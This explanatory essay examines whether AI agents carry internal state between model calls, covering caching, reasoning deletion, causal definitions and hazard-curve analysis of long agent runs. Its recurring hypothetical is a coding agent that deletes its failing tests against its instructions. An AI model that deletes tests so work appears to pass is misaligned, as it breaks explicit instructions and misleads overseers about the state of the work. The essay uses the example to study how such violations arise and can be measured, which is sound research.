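# Persistent internal state in AI agents across separate model calls

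## What passes from one model call to the next?

An AI agent is a program that performs a task by calling a language model many times. At each call, the model writes the next step, such as a command to run. The program carries out that step, adds the result to its record of the task and calls the model again. The benchmarks in *TripleKV* (2026), a paper on running agents efficiently, include tasks of up to 100 calls, with inputs as long as 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

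An agent's behaviour can change over a long run. For example, it may become more likely to break a rule, as if pressure were building up inside it. The change could come from carried state, meaning values inside the model that survive from one call to the next and affect behaviour beyond what the written record determines. Or each call could start afresh and work out the same condition again from the record. The two look much alike from outside, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what passes between calls.

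### The first call

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a software project's README file. The request goes to the harness, an ordinary program that stores records, runs tools and builds each input for the model. The harness gathers general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may use (one of them runs shell commands), a note on file permissions and network access, any instructions from the developer, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and shell, and the user's message. It sends everything to OpenAI's server.

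The server combines these parts into one long prompt made of tokens, which are numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. OpenAI puts its own hidden system message before the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the conversation. The labels that mark who wrote what are also tokens in this prompt, as Ronacher (2025) points out in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, so the model has no separate channel for its own earlier words.

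The model processes these tokens with its weights, the numbers set by training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that the weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model does not keep learning while people use it. The second call of the Codex run therefore uses the same weights as the first. But the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for every token in each layer, vary with the input.

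Information moves between tokens through attention. In the standard design, a layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. For the token at position i:

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

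Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of a key. When the model is about to write a file name, attention lets it draw on the place in the input where the user typed "README.md". The sum covers only position i and earlier positions, so later text cannot change the key or value of an earlier token. Providers' caching depends on this.

Before generating any output, the model processes the whole input in a stage called prefill. *MORTIS* (2026) describes the result as a set of attention states in a key-value cache, or KV cache. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the chosen token is added to the sequence. Because the cache already holds the keys and values of past tokens, the model does not have to recompute them for each new token (*SwiftCache*, 2026). Sampling usually involves chance, so identical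 inputs can lead to different actions.

In Bolin's example, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The request ends there. The call boundary is the point between the end of this model call and the start of the next one.

### The second call

The harness runs the command and gets back the text of the file. It then builds a new input from the original five items, followed by the reasoning item, the tool call and the tool's output. A shared identifier links the output to the call. The serialised history is the record of earlier messages, actions and results that the harness sends in this way. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and Bolin notes that OpenAI's engineers designed it that way.

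Each request contains the full context. OpenAI's server can store the conversation so that the harness sends only the new part. Codex doesn't use this option, mainly because requests without stored state also work for customers who forbid OpenAI to retain their data. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, also sends the full context every time because the model "doesn't remember anything between requests", according to Anthropic's user guide *Prompt caching*.

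The loop continues until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that final answer a turn. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and the difference between a turn and a call matters for what happens to the model's reasoning.

Resending the whole history with every call adds up quickly. If an agent's input grows by 1,000 tokens at each of 100 calls, its last input is 100,000 tokens long, but over the run it sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 5.05 million tokens. All but 100,000 of those tokens repeat earlier input.

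The new request contains the tokens that the model chose, but not its activations or the probabilities of the tokens it might have chosen instead. If the model nearly wrote a different command before settling on `cat README.md`, the text of the command doesn't show it.

The harness also shortens, or compacts, the history when it nears the limit of the model's context window, the number of tokens the model can handle in one call. Claude Code asks the model for a summary and replaces the earlier messages with it. Codex asks OpenAI's server for a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Bolin does not say what this item contains, and the developer cannot read it.

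### Why some formats remove earlier reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In the Codex example, the harness sends this reasoning back with the next call. Other systems delete it at some point, and the rules differ from model to model.

Developers drop earlier reasoning mainly to save space in the context window. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) observes that reasoning can take up most of the window in a long exchange. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) tells developers using DiffusionGemma, Google's open model, to leave previous hidden thoughts out of the conversation history and include only the final response.

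Deleting reasoning in the middle of a task can make the model repeat work. DeepSeek's R1 model discarded its reasoning as soon as a second round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that when the company applied this rule to an agent, the model had to reason through the entire problem again after each tool call. DeepSeek changed the rule to keep reasoning while only tool results come in and discard it when the user sends a new message. The tool calls and their results remain either way. OpenAI set a similar rule for its open-weight models in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), keeping the reasoning during a series of tool calls and dropping it once the model has given its final answer.

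Under rules like these, reasoning is deleted between turns, not between calls within a turn. An agent that works for 100 calls on a single instruction keeps its reasoning throughout, unless compaction removes it. However, some harnesses, such as Roo Code and Terminus, pass tool results to the model as user messages. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this can trigger the deletion rule after every action, so two agents with the same model and task can have quite different histories in their context.

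Newer models tend to keep more of their earlier reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps all reasoning across user messages when it is using tools but still discards it in ordinary chat. By default, OpenAI left out reasoning from earlier turns before GPT-5.6 and has included it since. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards keep reasoning from all earlier turns, while older ones keep only reasoning from the current turn. If a developer sends an older model the reasoning from a finished turn, the server removes it before the model processes the conversation.

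Keeping a model's earlier reasoning has a modest measured benefit. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* compared versions of Qwen, a family of open models, with and without it on a test of multi-turn tool use. Scores were roughly 2 to 5 per cent higher with the reasoning kept.

### Prefix caching

The server usually doesn't have to process all 5.05 million tokens in the earlier example from scratch, which would take a lot of computation. *PCR* (2026) explains that two inputs that begin with the same tokens produce the same cache entries for those tokens, because later text cannot alter the keys and values of earlier tokens. A provider can therefore save the entries from one call and reuse them in the next, which is called prefix caching. This suits agents well because consecutive requests from the same agent share nearly their whole prefix, as *TripleKV*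 found.

The match has to be exact. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it also matches, according to *Fairway* (2026). Suppose the first input is 5,000 tokens long and the second adds 600. The server can reuse 312 full blocks, which cover 4,992 tokens, and process only the remaining 608. If the harness also changes a single token at position 100, which is in the seventh block, the server can reuse only the first 96 tokens and has to process the other 5,504. Codex once had a bug of this kind, in which its harness listed some tools in an inconsistent order. Because tool definitions sit near the front of the prompt, the cached entries no longer matched.

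Saved entries do not last long. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page for API developers lists a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts with each use, and a one-hour option at a higher price. Anthropic holds the entries in memory only and never shares them between customers. For its recent models, OpenAI offers minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours. OpenAI's entries are stored on individual machines, and a request that lands on a different machine cannot use them. A slow tool or a busy server can therefore determine whether a call reuses old entries or computes new ones, with no difference in the text.

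Even a successful match may not cover everything from the previous call. Anthropic saves entries for a request's input but not for the response. On the next call, the server reuses the entries for the old input but computes new ones for the model's previous response.

Providers treat caching purely as a way to save work, and Anthropic tells developers that the response is identical with or without it. Ronacher, a software developer, argues instead that resending the tokens restores the text but not the exact working state the model had built up. Ronacher offers no measurements and acknowledges that the account may miss some subtleties. Experiments would be needed to show whether the difference exists and whether it is ever large enough to change what an agent does.

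### The possible carriers

A carrier is anything that takes information from one model call to the next and affects later behaviour. There are six candidates, including the history, the reasoning and the KV cache.

Stored files are one way to pass information between model calls. An agent can write notes or code to disk in one call and read them in another. A file affects the model only once its text enters an input, so changes may not take effect immediately. For example, Claude Code reads its main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of a session, and an edit during the session has no effect until the harness loads the file again.

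Only some models have recurrent state. Some designs replace part of the attention mechanism with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. Unlike a list of keys and values, this summary cannot be cut at an arbitrary point. Serving systems therefore save copies at chosen positions, and a later call can resume only from one of those, as *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) describes.

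The slowest way for information to pass from one call to a later one is through changes to the model's weights. Ordinary calls don't change the weights, but a company may use logs of past conversations to train a later version of the model. Lin includes this path in a diagram of how such systems work.

| Possible carrier | Who holds it between calls | Can a developer read it? |
|---|---|---|
| History text: messages, actions, tool results | The harness, or the provider if the developer chooses stored conversations | Yes, apart from the tokens that the provider adds |
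| Stored files: notes, code, instruction files | The computer or service where the agent works | Yes, with access to that computer or service |
| Reasoning items and encrypted compaction items | The harness, often as encrypted data that only the provider can open, or the provider's server | At most a summary with the main closed models; in full with open-weight models |
| KV cache | The machines that run the model, usually for minutes or hours | No with a closed model, where the provider reports only token counts; yes, as raw numbers, on the developer's own machines |
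| Recurrent state, in models that have one | The machines that run the model, as saved copies | Only on the developer's own machines, as raw numbers |
| Changed weights | Whoever trains or hosts the model | Only with open-weight models, as raw numbers |

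## What would count as persistent internal state?

All six carriers can take information from one call to the next, but several do so as text in the next input. If an agent turns reckless after its record fills up with failed attempts, the record may be enough to explain the change. Persistent internal state would have to explain something about the agent's behavior that the record cannot.

To make this precise, consider one moment in a run, just before a model call. Let H be the serialised history that the harness is about to send, including any encrypted reasoning that the developer cannot read. Let Z be the internal state that earlier calls left behind, such as saved cache entries, and let Y be the agent's next action. The state is reconstructed if Y is independent of Z given H:

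P(Y | H = h, Z = z) = P(Y | H = h) for all h and z

Someone who knows the history then learns nothing more about the next action by also inspecting the leftover state. The state is carried if setting Z to another value, with H held fixed, changes the distribution of Y:

P(Y | H = h, do(Z = z₁)) ≠ P(Y | H = h, do(Z = z₂)) for some h, z₁ and z₂

"Do" is standard notation in the study of causation. It means that an experimenter sets Z to a value instead of observing cases where Z happens to have that value.

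Suppose a coding agent's tests have just failed for the fifth time, and it could delete them, though its instructions forbid this. Take 2,000 copies of the agent with identical histories, and put 1,000 in an internal state called "calm" and 1,000 in one called "strained". If 100 calm copies and 300 strained copies delete the tests, the chance of a violation is 10% under one value of Z and 30% under the other, so the state is carried. If 100 copies in each group delete them, the chance is 10% under both, so whatever "strained" means inside the model, it doesn't affect this action.

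Transcripts alone would not reveal the carried state. In the 10% and 30% case, an observer who cannot see Z would find that 20% of agents with this history break the rule. Agents with no carried state and a steady 20% risk would produce the same figure.

### Why correlation between Z and Y is not enough

Researchers can sometimes read a model's internal state with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the activations. Even if a probe for strain gave high readings before most violations, that wouldn't show that strain causes them, because the history could be producing both.

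Suppose half of all runs have an easy history and a 10% chance of a violation, and the other half have a hard history and a 30% chance. Z has no effect in either group. The probe reads "strained" in 10% of the easy runs and 90% of the hard ones. Of the runs it reads as strained, 90% therefore have a hard history, so their violation rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%, or 28%. The rate for calm runs is 12%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the difference in histories, and comparing runs with the same type of history removes it.

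A probe can also pick up information that the model has but does not use. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which an agent moves files and must leave locked ones alone. A background job occasionally reports that it has switched a file's lock, without giving the new setting. The history determines the current setting but never states it, so the agent has to work it out from the record. When the models acted without reasoning first, their answers about the locks and their choice of command depended on different parts of the prompt, and a correct reading of the locks did not guarantee a safe command.

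Comparing runs with identical histories removes one source of false correlation, but others can remain. For example, a provider might send some requests to a slightly different version of the model that leaves different cache entries and breaks rules at a different rate. Z and Y would then be correlated even with H fixed, although changing Z might not affect Y. The definition of carried state is therefore based on what happens when someone sets Z.

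### Why a complete token record leaves nothing over

For a standard transformer with fixed weights, there is a strong argument that the KV cache cannot be carried state as long as the history is complete. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so the first layer's result at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. The second layer works on the results of the first, and the same holds there and in every later layer. Each cached key and value is therefore a function of the tokens up to its position:

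KV_i = F(t₁, …, t_i)

Here F is the model with its weights. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states this as a lemma and concludes that the cache "contains no additional information beyond what is in the tokens".

If H contains every token, then Z = F(H). Two runs with the same H must have the same Z, so Z adds no information beyond H. This is true even when sampling is random, because chance affects which tokens the model writes, and those tokens become part of H. It is also true when the model nearly wrote a command that doesn't appear in the text. The model computed that command's probability from the preceding tokens, and the next call computes the same activations when it processes those tokens again.

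Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens twice, once with a cache and once by reprocessing the whole sequence at every step, always picking the most probable token. All 30 tokens matched in all six models, and recomputing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The models were small and the outputs short compared with an agent's, but the argument does not depend on size.

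In one of their tests, a different method of recomputing the cache reduced Gemma 3-4B's accuracy on a sentence-completion benchmark from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. Most of that model's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the method did not reproduce the window's limits or its way of numbering positions. Both follow from the token sequence, so the test is not a counterexample, because the method lost information that the tokens still contained.

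The cache can still affect behaviour. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the activations of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while it computed the cache for the first turn of a conversation. Although the text stayed the same, the model could detect in a later turn that something had changed. So setting Z with H fixed did change Y. But no ordinary call would have produced that altered cache from that text. To be useful, the definition must restrict z₁ and z₂ to states that earlier calls could have left behind with the same H. Otherwise almost every model with a cache would count as having carried state.

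*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, reports that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal representations. This ability alone doesn't show that state persists between calls, because a new call can recompute any representations that came from ordinary processing of the text.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation cannot guarantee both that its secret stays fixed and that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. Suppose the agent has chosen a secret word, the board shows _A_E, GAME and LATE are both still possible, and the player guesses T. The agent should reveal the letter if the word is LATE and say that there is no T if it is GAME. The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply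 from the same distribution, which cannot be right every time for both words. The proof does not apply to an agent that gets its own private reasoning back with each call, because it can keep the word there.

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the text is complete, the weights are fixed and the arithmetic is exact. Each of these assumptions can be false in real systems.

Suppose a model writes some reasoning, R, and then a command, and the harness later deletes R. The chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 do this by default, according to Mouseli and Moayedi. The model computed the keys and values for the command with R in view, so those entries depend on R as well as on the text that remains:

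Z = F(H, R)

Two runs can now have the same H but different Z. However, deleting text does not by itself produce carried state. Under ordinary prefix caching, the server recomputes every entry after the cut, so those entries lose the influence of R. That influence survives only if a system removes the text but keeps the entries the model computed from it.

The weights are part of F, so changing them changes how the model processes the same history. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines memory as any persistent state, written during training or use, that the model can later draw on and that reliably influences its output. This definition is broad enough to include changes to the weights. The paper describes editing methods that rewrite facts in a model's weights, in one case tens of thousands of facts. An agent whose weights changed after every call in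 response to what had just happened would certainly have carried state. But if a provider swapped in a new model halfway through a run, the agent might behave differently without carrying anything over, since the new weights would contain nothing about that run.

Recurrent state is a less obvious case. A recurrent model updates its summary by the rule S_i = G(S_{i−1}, t_i), so the summary is again a function of all the tokens so far, and running the complete text through the model would rebuild it. The exception is a system that keeps the summary after dropping the text. Transformer-XL, an older design that Zhang and colleagues discuss, does something similar. It splits long text into segments and lets the model use stored activations from earlier segments, whose text is no longer in the current input.

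The remaining exception is numerical. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Rounding differences inside a model are far smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks.

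This can happen when a server reuses a cache instead of recomputing it. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared three open models with and without a cache. About 1% of tokens differed in 16-bit arithmetic, and none differed in the more precise 32-bit arithmetic. In another experiment, every pair of 16-bit outputs differed, but the gap between the models' predictions was about a hundred times as large as in the first, which seems too large for rounding alone to explain.

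Most such differences are noise for the purposes of persistence. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that identical requests can get different answers mainly because the server groups them with varying numbers of other users' requests, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The result depends on how busy the server is, not on the agent's past. One can write Z = F(H) + ε, where ε is the numerical error. This error could survive in a saved cache and even change an action, but it would matter for persistence only if it contained information about the run that H does not. Whether the server used a cache at all might indicate roughly how long the last tool call took, but it is hard to see how it could record a growing pressure to break a rule.

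### The dispute over "stateless"

People often describe language models as stateless, but they disagree about what that implies. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that agents built on these models remain "ontologically stateless" even with external memory and tools. They say that a language model, unlike a traditional agent, doesn't move from one state to another between calls, so any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises and resends earlier text. They conclude that these agents have trouble meeting basic conditions of agency, such as remaining the same agent within and across sessions.

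In networking, "stateless" describes what the machines keep. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) cites a scheme in which a stateless system retains nothing, soft state is a temporary cache, session state lasts for one user session, and hard state is long-term memory. Under this scheme, a server with a prefix cache has soft state, and one that stores a developer's conversation has session state. Neither necessarily involves carried state, because the cache and the stored conversation may add nothing to H.

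Zechner (2025) replied on the same day, in *Armin is wrong and here's why*, to Ronacher's view that resending text does not restore the model's exact working state. Zechner calls the prefix cache derived state and says developers should treat it purely as a way to improve performance. Zechner also sees little difficulty in encrypted reasoning, since the developer returns what the server sent, as a web browser returns a cookie.

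Ronacher and Zechner are closer than the title suggests. Ronacher also likens the cache to derived state, and much of Ronacher's complaint is about things providers hide, such as search results that the developer receives only in encrypted form. If H means the text a developer can read, Ronacher is right that it leaves things out. If H means every token the model processes, the determinism argument supports Zechner, apart from the exceptions above. Zechner also points to a larger gap, which arises because some providers give the model its own computer, where files build up that the developer cannot fully extract. Losing these files could ruin a run, but they are outside the model and so are not internal state.

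### Is a rebuilt state persistence enough?

A third view is that a state is persistent in every way that matters if each call reliably rebuilds it from the record. Philosophers have debated a version of this for chatbots. Jonathan Birch argues that the continuous companion a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. One reply might come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, with only a textual record to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer that the conversation itself can provide continuity. They take psychological continuity to be a chain of causes, such as an experience that later produces a memory, and see no reason for the chain to stay inside one running copy of a model.

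In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not to a particular piece of hardware. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* borrows his example of Amazon's online shopping cart, which keeps track of a customer's items while running on machines around the world.

Whether such entities have minds is a separate question. The point about continuity has a precise counterpart in decision theory, in the study of agents that cannot observe the true condition of their surroundings and must infer it from their past actions and observations. In principle, such an agent needs its whole history to choose well. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that it can use a belief state instead, which gives the probability of each possible condition s, given the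 starting belief b₀ and the history h:

b(s) = Pr(s | b₀, h)

The belief state is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the agent needs to make the best decision. The agent can update it with each new action and observation without going back to the full history.

For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and a test fails 80% of the time on a faulty machine and 20% of the time on a sound one. After one failed test, the probability of a fault is 80%. After a second, it is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 94%. A robot that stores the 80% and updates it after the second test gets the same answer as one that stores only the words "two failures" and recalculates from 50%. If both use the same rule to act on that probability, they will do the same thing.

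*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) sets out two conditions for a summary of an agent's history to fully replace that history. The summary must be enough to evaluate how well the agent will do and to predict the summary's own next value. Neither condition requires the summary to stay in memory between steps.

This weakens the contrast Perrier and Bennett draw. A robot with a stored belief is an ordinary agent with ordinary state transitions, but its belief is not carried state in the sense used here, because the history determines it. An agent can have a state, act on it and change it over time even if the record determines everything that persists.

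But the rebuilding has to be reliable, and a complete history does not guarantee that. In the file-moving task, the record was always enough to work out which files were locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B still tended to give the old setting after a lock changed.

The two kinds of robot also respond differently to a change in the record. If someone deletes the first failed test before the second takes place, the robot that stored its belief still arrives at 94%, while the one that rebuilds its belief arrives at 80%. The stored belief has now become carried state, since it reflects a test no longer in the record. Editing the record is enough to reset the rebuilding robot, but to reset the other, someone would also have to find and change the stored number.

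## What does a behavioural risk curve show?

Most studies of long agent runs do not alter the record. They count how many runs have broken a rule by each step and plot the result. The statistics come from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before a relapse or death. A risk that climbs as the run goes on does not by itself show that something is building up inside the agent.

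### Hazards and survival curves

For the coding agent that could delete its failing tests, the hazard is the probability that it does so at a given step if it hasn't already. If the hazard is 0.05 at the first step, 0.10 at the second and 0.20 at the third, then out of 1,000 runs, 50 delete the tests at the first step and 950 remain. At the second, 10% of those 950 delete them, leaving 855, and at the third another 171 do, leaving 684. The share of runs without a violation falls to 95%, then 85.5%, then 68.4%.

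The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates these shares from data. If n_j runs are still under observation at step j and d_j of them have the event there, then

S(t) = Π_{j ≤ t} (1 − d_j / n_j)

The formula works step by step because some runs end early for other reasons. Suppose 150 of the 950 surviving runs finish their task after the first step. Nobody knows what they would have done at the second step, so statisticians call them censored and leave them out of n₂. If 80 of the other 800 runs then delete the tests, the estimated hazard is still 0.10. Keeping the finished runs in the denominator would give 80/950, or about 0.084. The method assumes that censored runs would have behaved like the rest.

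The restricted mean survival time is the area under the curve up to a chosen limit. Over three steps it is 1 + 0.95 + 0.855, so a run lasts an average of 2.805 of the first three steps.

To compare conditions, researchers often fit a discrete-time hazard model:

logit h_i(t) = log[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = α_t + X_i β

Here h_i(t) is the hazard for run i at step t, and X_i describes the run's condition, such as which instructions the agent received. Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 turns a hazard of 0.05 into about 0.095 and a hazard of 0.20 into about 0.33.

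The term α_t is a separate number for each step. It includes the effect of anything that makes step 14 riskier or safer than step 3 in all runs alike, which could be a longer history, a step number in the prompt or a hidden counter in the model. Fitting the statistical model estimates the size of α_t but doesn't identify its cause.

### The marshmallow experiments

In the Stanford marshmallow test, a child could eat one treat immediately or wait and receive two. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts this test into a 20-step game for AI agents. At each step, the agent answers "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end earns two.

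The experiment consisted of 84,540 runs of the game with eight models, mostly small or older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. The runs varied in whether agents could see other agents' choices and whether they were required or only allowed to question themselves with a special tool. The agents' instructions also varied their age (child, adult, senior or none) and their attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none). Together, these factors give 64 conditions. About one run in six ended with the agent eating, and in 6.2% of all runs it ate at the first decision.

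*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of the same game with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In this study, 24.1% of agents ate, more than half of them at the first decision. The restricted mean was 14.8 steps, compared with about 16.5 in the eight-model study.

Both studies fitted the hazard model above and reported these odds ratios for eating at a given step:

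| Comparison | Eight models (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Manakina and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Child persona, against adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior persona, against adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
| Likes sweets, against craves them | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral about sweets, against craves them | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No stated attitude, against craves them | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Must question itself, against may | 1.10 | 1.42 |
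| Alone, against seeing other agents | 0.99 | 0.78 |

If an adult persona had a 1% hazard at some step, a child persona's hazard would be about 8% with an odds ratio of 8.65 and about 40% with an odds ratio of 66.3. Seeing other agents had a clear effect with Gemini alone, but almost none across the eight models.

Manakina and colleagues present the persona results as a test of "internal state", by which they mean the instructions about age and appetite in the agent's prompt. When they removed both kinds of instruction, the share of agents that waited to the end came close to 100%. This is good evidence that the wording of a prompt can greatly change the hazard, but it doesn't help establish whether anything inside the model survives from one step to the next.

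The timing of failures looks more like a build-up, at least in some models. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low for nearly the whole game, and Gemini's was concentrated in the first few minutes. The hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked early, then rose again in minutes 14 to 19.

The agents' explanations changed too. Bogdanov and colleagues collected the last thought before each early exit and had another model sort these thoughts into seven categories. In the first minutes, 42.6% of the failing agents cited impulse or craving, but in the last minutes only 16.0% did. The share citing fatigue was 10.6% over the whole game and 19.7% in the last minutes. Words about duration, such as "waited" and "still", rose from 1.56 to 3.97 per 100 words.

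Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that models have learned how people talk about self-control, and that the game also prompts such talk, since an agent has a long wait to mention in minute 17 but not in minute 1. They leave open which matters more, but they do not think the models were really using up some internal resource.

The percentages are also shares of failures, so fatigue's share can rise simply because impulsive failures become less common. If fatigue was mentioned in 5 of 100 early failures and 4 of 20 late ones, its share would rise from 5% to 20% even though the number of such failures fell.

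The agents could read how long they had been waiting, because the prompt at each step included a line such as "Minute 1 of 20 has passed", along with the history. Manakina and colleagues added this reminder because language models have no inherent sense of time. An agent that becomes more willing to eat in minute 17 may be responding to the number 17, to the three minutes left, or to the sixteen earlier answers in its history.

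### Two agents with the same curve

A hypothetical agent reads the minute in its prompt and eats with probability 0.05 in minute one, 0.10 in minute two and 0.20 in minute three. A second agent ignores the minute in its prompt and uses a hidden counter that persists between calls and increases by one with each call. Its probability of eating is 0.05 when the counter is at 1, 0.10 at 2 and 0.20 at 3. The counter always equals the minute, so the two agents have the same hazard at every step. For both, the expected share of runs in which the agent has not yet eaten is 95% after minute one, 85.5% after minute two and 68.4% after minute three. A million more runs would estimate this curve more precisely but would not show which agent produced it.

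In the notation of the previous section, where H is the history, Z the leftover internal state and Y the next action, the hazard on such a curve is

h(t) = E[P(Y_t = event | H_t, Z_t) | no event before t]

The average covers all the histories and leftover states that occur at step t. If Z changes along with something in H, we can't tell from the data which of the two the agent depends on. Separating them requires intervening on the agent, for example by writing a false minute into the prompt, as well as plotting its failures.

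A flat curve is also weak evidence that nothing is changing. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, treat an event as the end of an unobserved underlying process. In one of their examples, a process moves among five positions, and the event happens when it drops from position 1 to 0. It moves up at a rate of 1.5 and down at a rate of 1.0. The hazard falls over time if every case starts at position 1, rises and then falls if every case starts at position 3, and rises if every case starts at position 5.

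One mixture of starting positions also makes the hazard exactly constant, with 3.7% of cases at position 1, 43% at position 5 and the rest in between. The effects of cases leaving and cases moving then balance, so the hazard stays at 0.037. The curve is flat even though each case has a persistent state that affects its risk.

### Differences between runs

The runs in each example so far have been alike. Real runs differ, and this can change the shape of a curve even if each run's hazard stays constant. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs have a constant hazard of 0.4 and the other 500 have a hazard of zero. At the first step, 200 runs have the event, so the pooled hazard is 200/1,000, or 0.20. That leaves 300 risky runs, of which 120 have the event at the second step, so the pooled hazard is 120/800, or 0.15. At the third step it is 72/680, or about 0.11. The pooled hazard falls because the risky runs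 drop out as they have the event, but the curve could be mistaken for evidence that the agents are learning restraint.

A second group of 1,000 runs all start in a hidden state called "tempted", with a hazard of 0.20. After each step, a quarter of the surviving tempted runs settle permanently and have no further risk. The first step again produces 200 events. Of the 800 survivors, 600 are still tempted, and 20% of them, or 120, have the event at the second step. Of the 480 tempted runs left, 360 stay tempted, and 72 of those have the event at the third step. These counts match the other group's, as do the counts at every later step, even though the hidden state changes over time in this group and stays fixed in the other.

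Statisticians have studied this problem in general form. *On the Non-uniqueness of Representations of Coxian Phase-Type Distributions* (2019) studies models in which a process passes through a sequence of hidden phases before the event. Different sets of phases can produce exactly the same distribution of event times, so we cannot tell from the data alone which set is correct. The paper gives a method for finding all the equivalent versions from a single fit.

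A real example is the death rate after a heart attack, which is very high at first and then falls sharply. Two explanations both produce this falling curve. One is that some patients were much frailer than others from the start, and a model built on that idea fits the data well. The other, from Aalen and Gjessing, is that every patient starts out close to death and the survivors move away from it.

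Mixing also distorts comparisons between conditions. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, imagine a trial in which half the patients have a gene that raises their hazard from 0.1 to 0.5. In the control group, the pooled hazard falls from 0.3 to about 0.15 by time 5, because only 21 of the 173 survivors have the gene. The treatment halves every patient's hazard, but it also keeps more of the high-risk patients alive, so the hazard ratio between the two groups rises from 0.5 to about 0.7, as if the treatment were wearing off. Bartlett and colleagues made the example extreme on purpose and note that the distortion is smaller when events are rare or patients differ less.

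The marshmallow curves pool conditions with very different risks. Agents told that they are children who crave sweets tend to eat early and drop out, so we would expect a sharp peak followed by a long period in which few agents eat, even if each agent's hazard were constant. Bogdanov and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their data. The share of peers that surviving agents had seen eating could fall over time, because the agents that had seen the most eating were more likely to have eaten themselves.

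Mixing runs with constant hazards can't explain a rise, because the riskier runs leave sooner and the pooled hazard can only fall. The late rise in Llama 3.1 8B therefore suggests that something changed within runs. The obvious candidates are the minute and the history in the prompt, which both change at every step.

### Within-task hazards

The same difficulty arises in a debate about how agents fail on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots the share of tasks an agent completes against the time a human needs for them. Ord first proposed that an agent's failure rate is constant, but later concluded from such data, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that an agent becomes less likely to fail per unit of time as it gets further into a task.

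Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves cannot support that conclusion. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β)

where t is the human time and m is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If β is 1 or less, the curve is a mixture of constant hazards, so every task could have a constant failure rate, with hard tasks simply having higher ones. Zhao then lets the hazard change during a task and gives task i a success probability of

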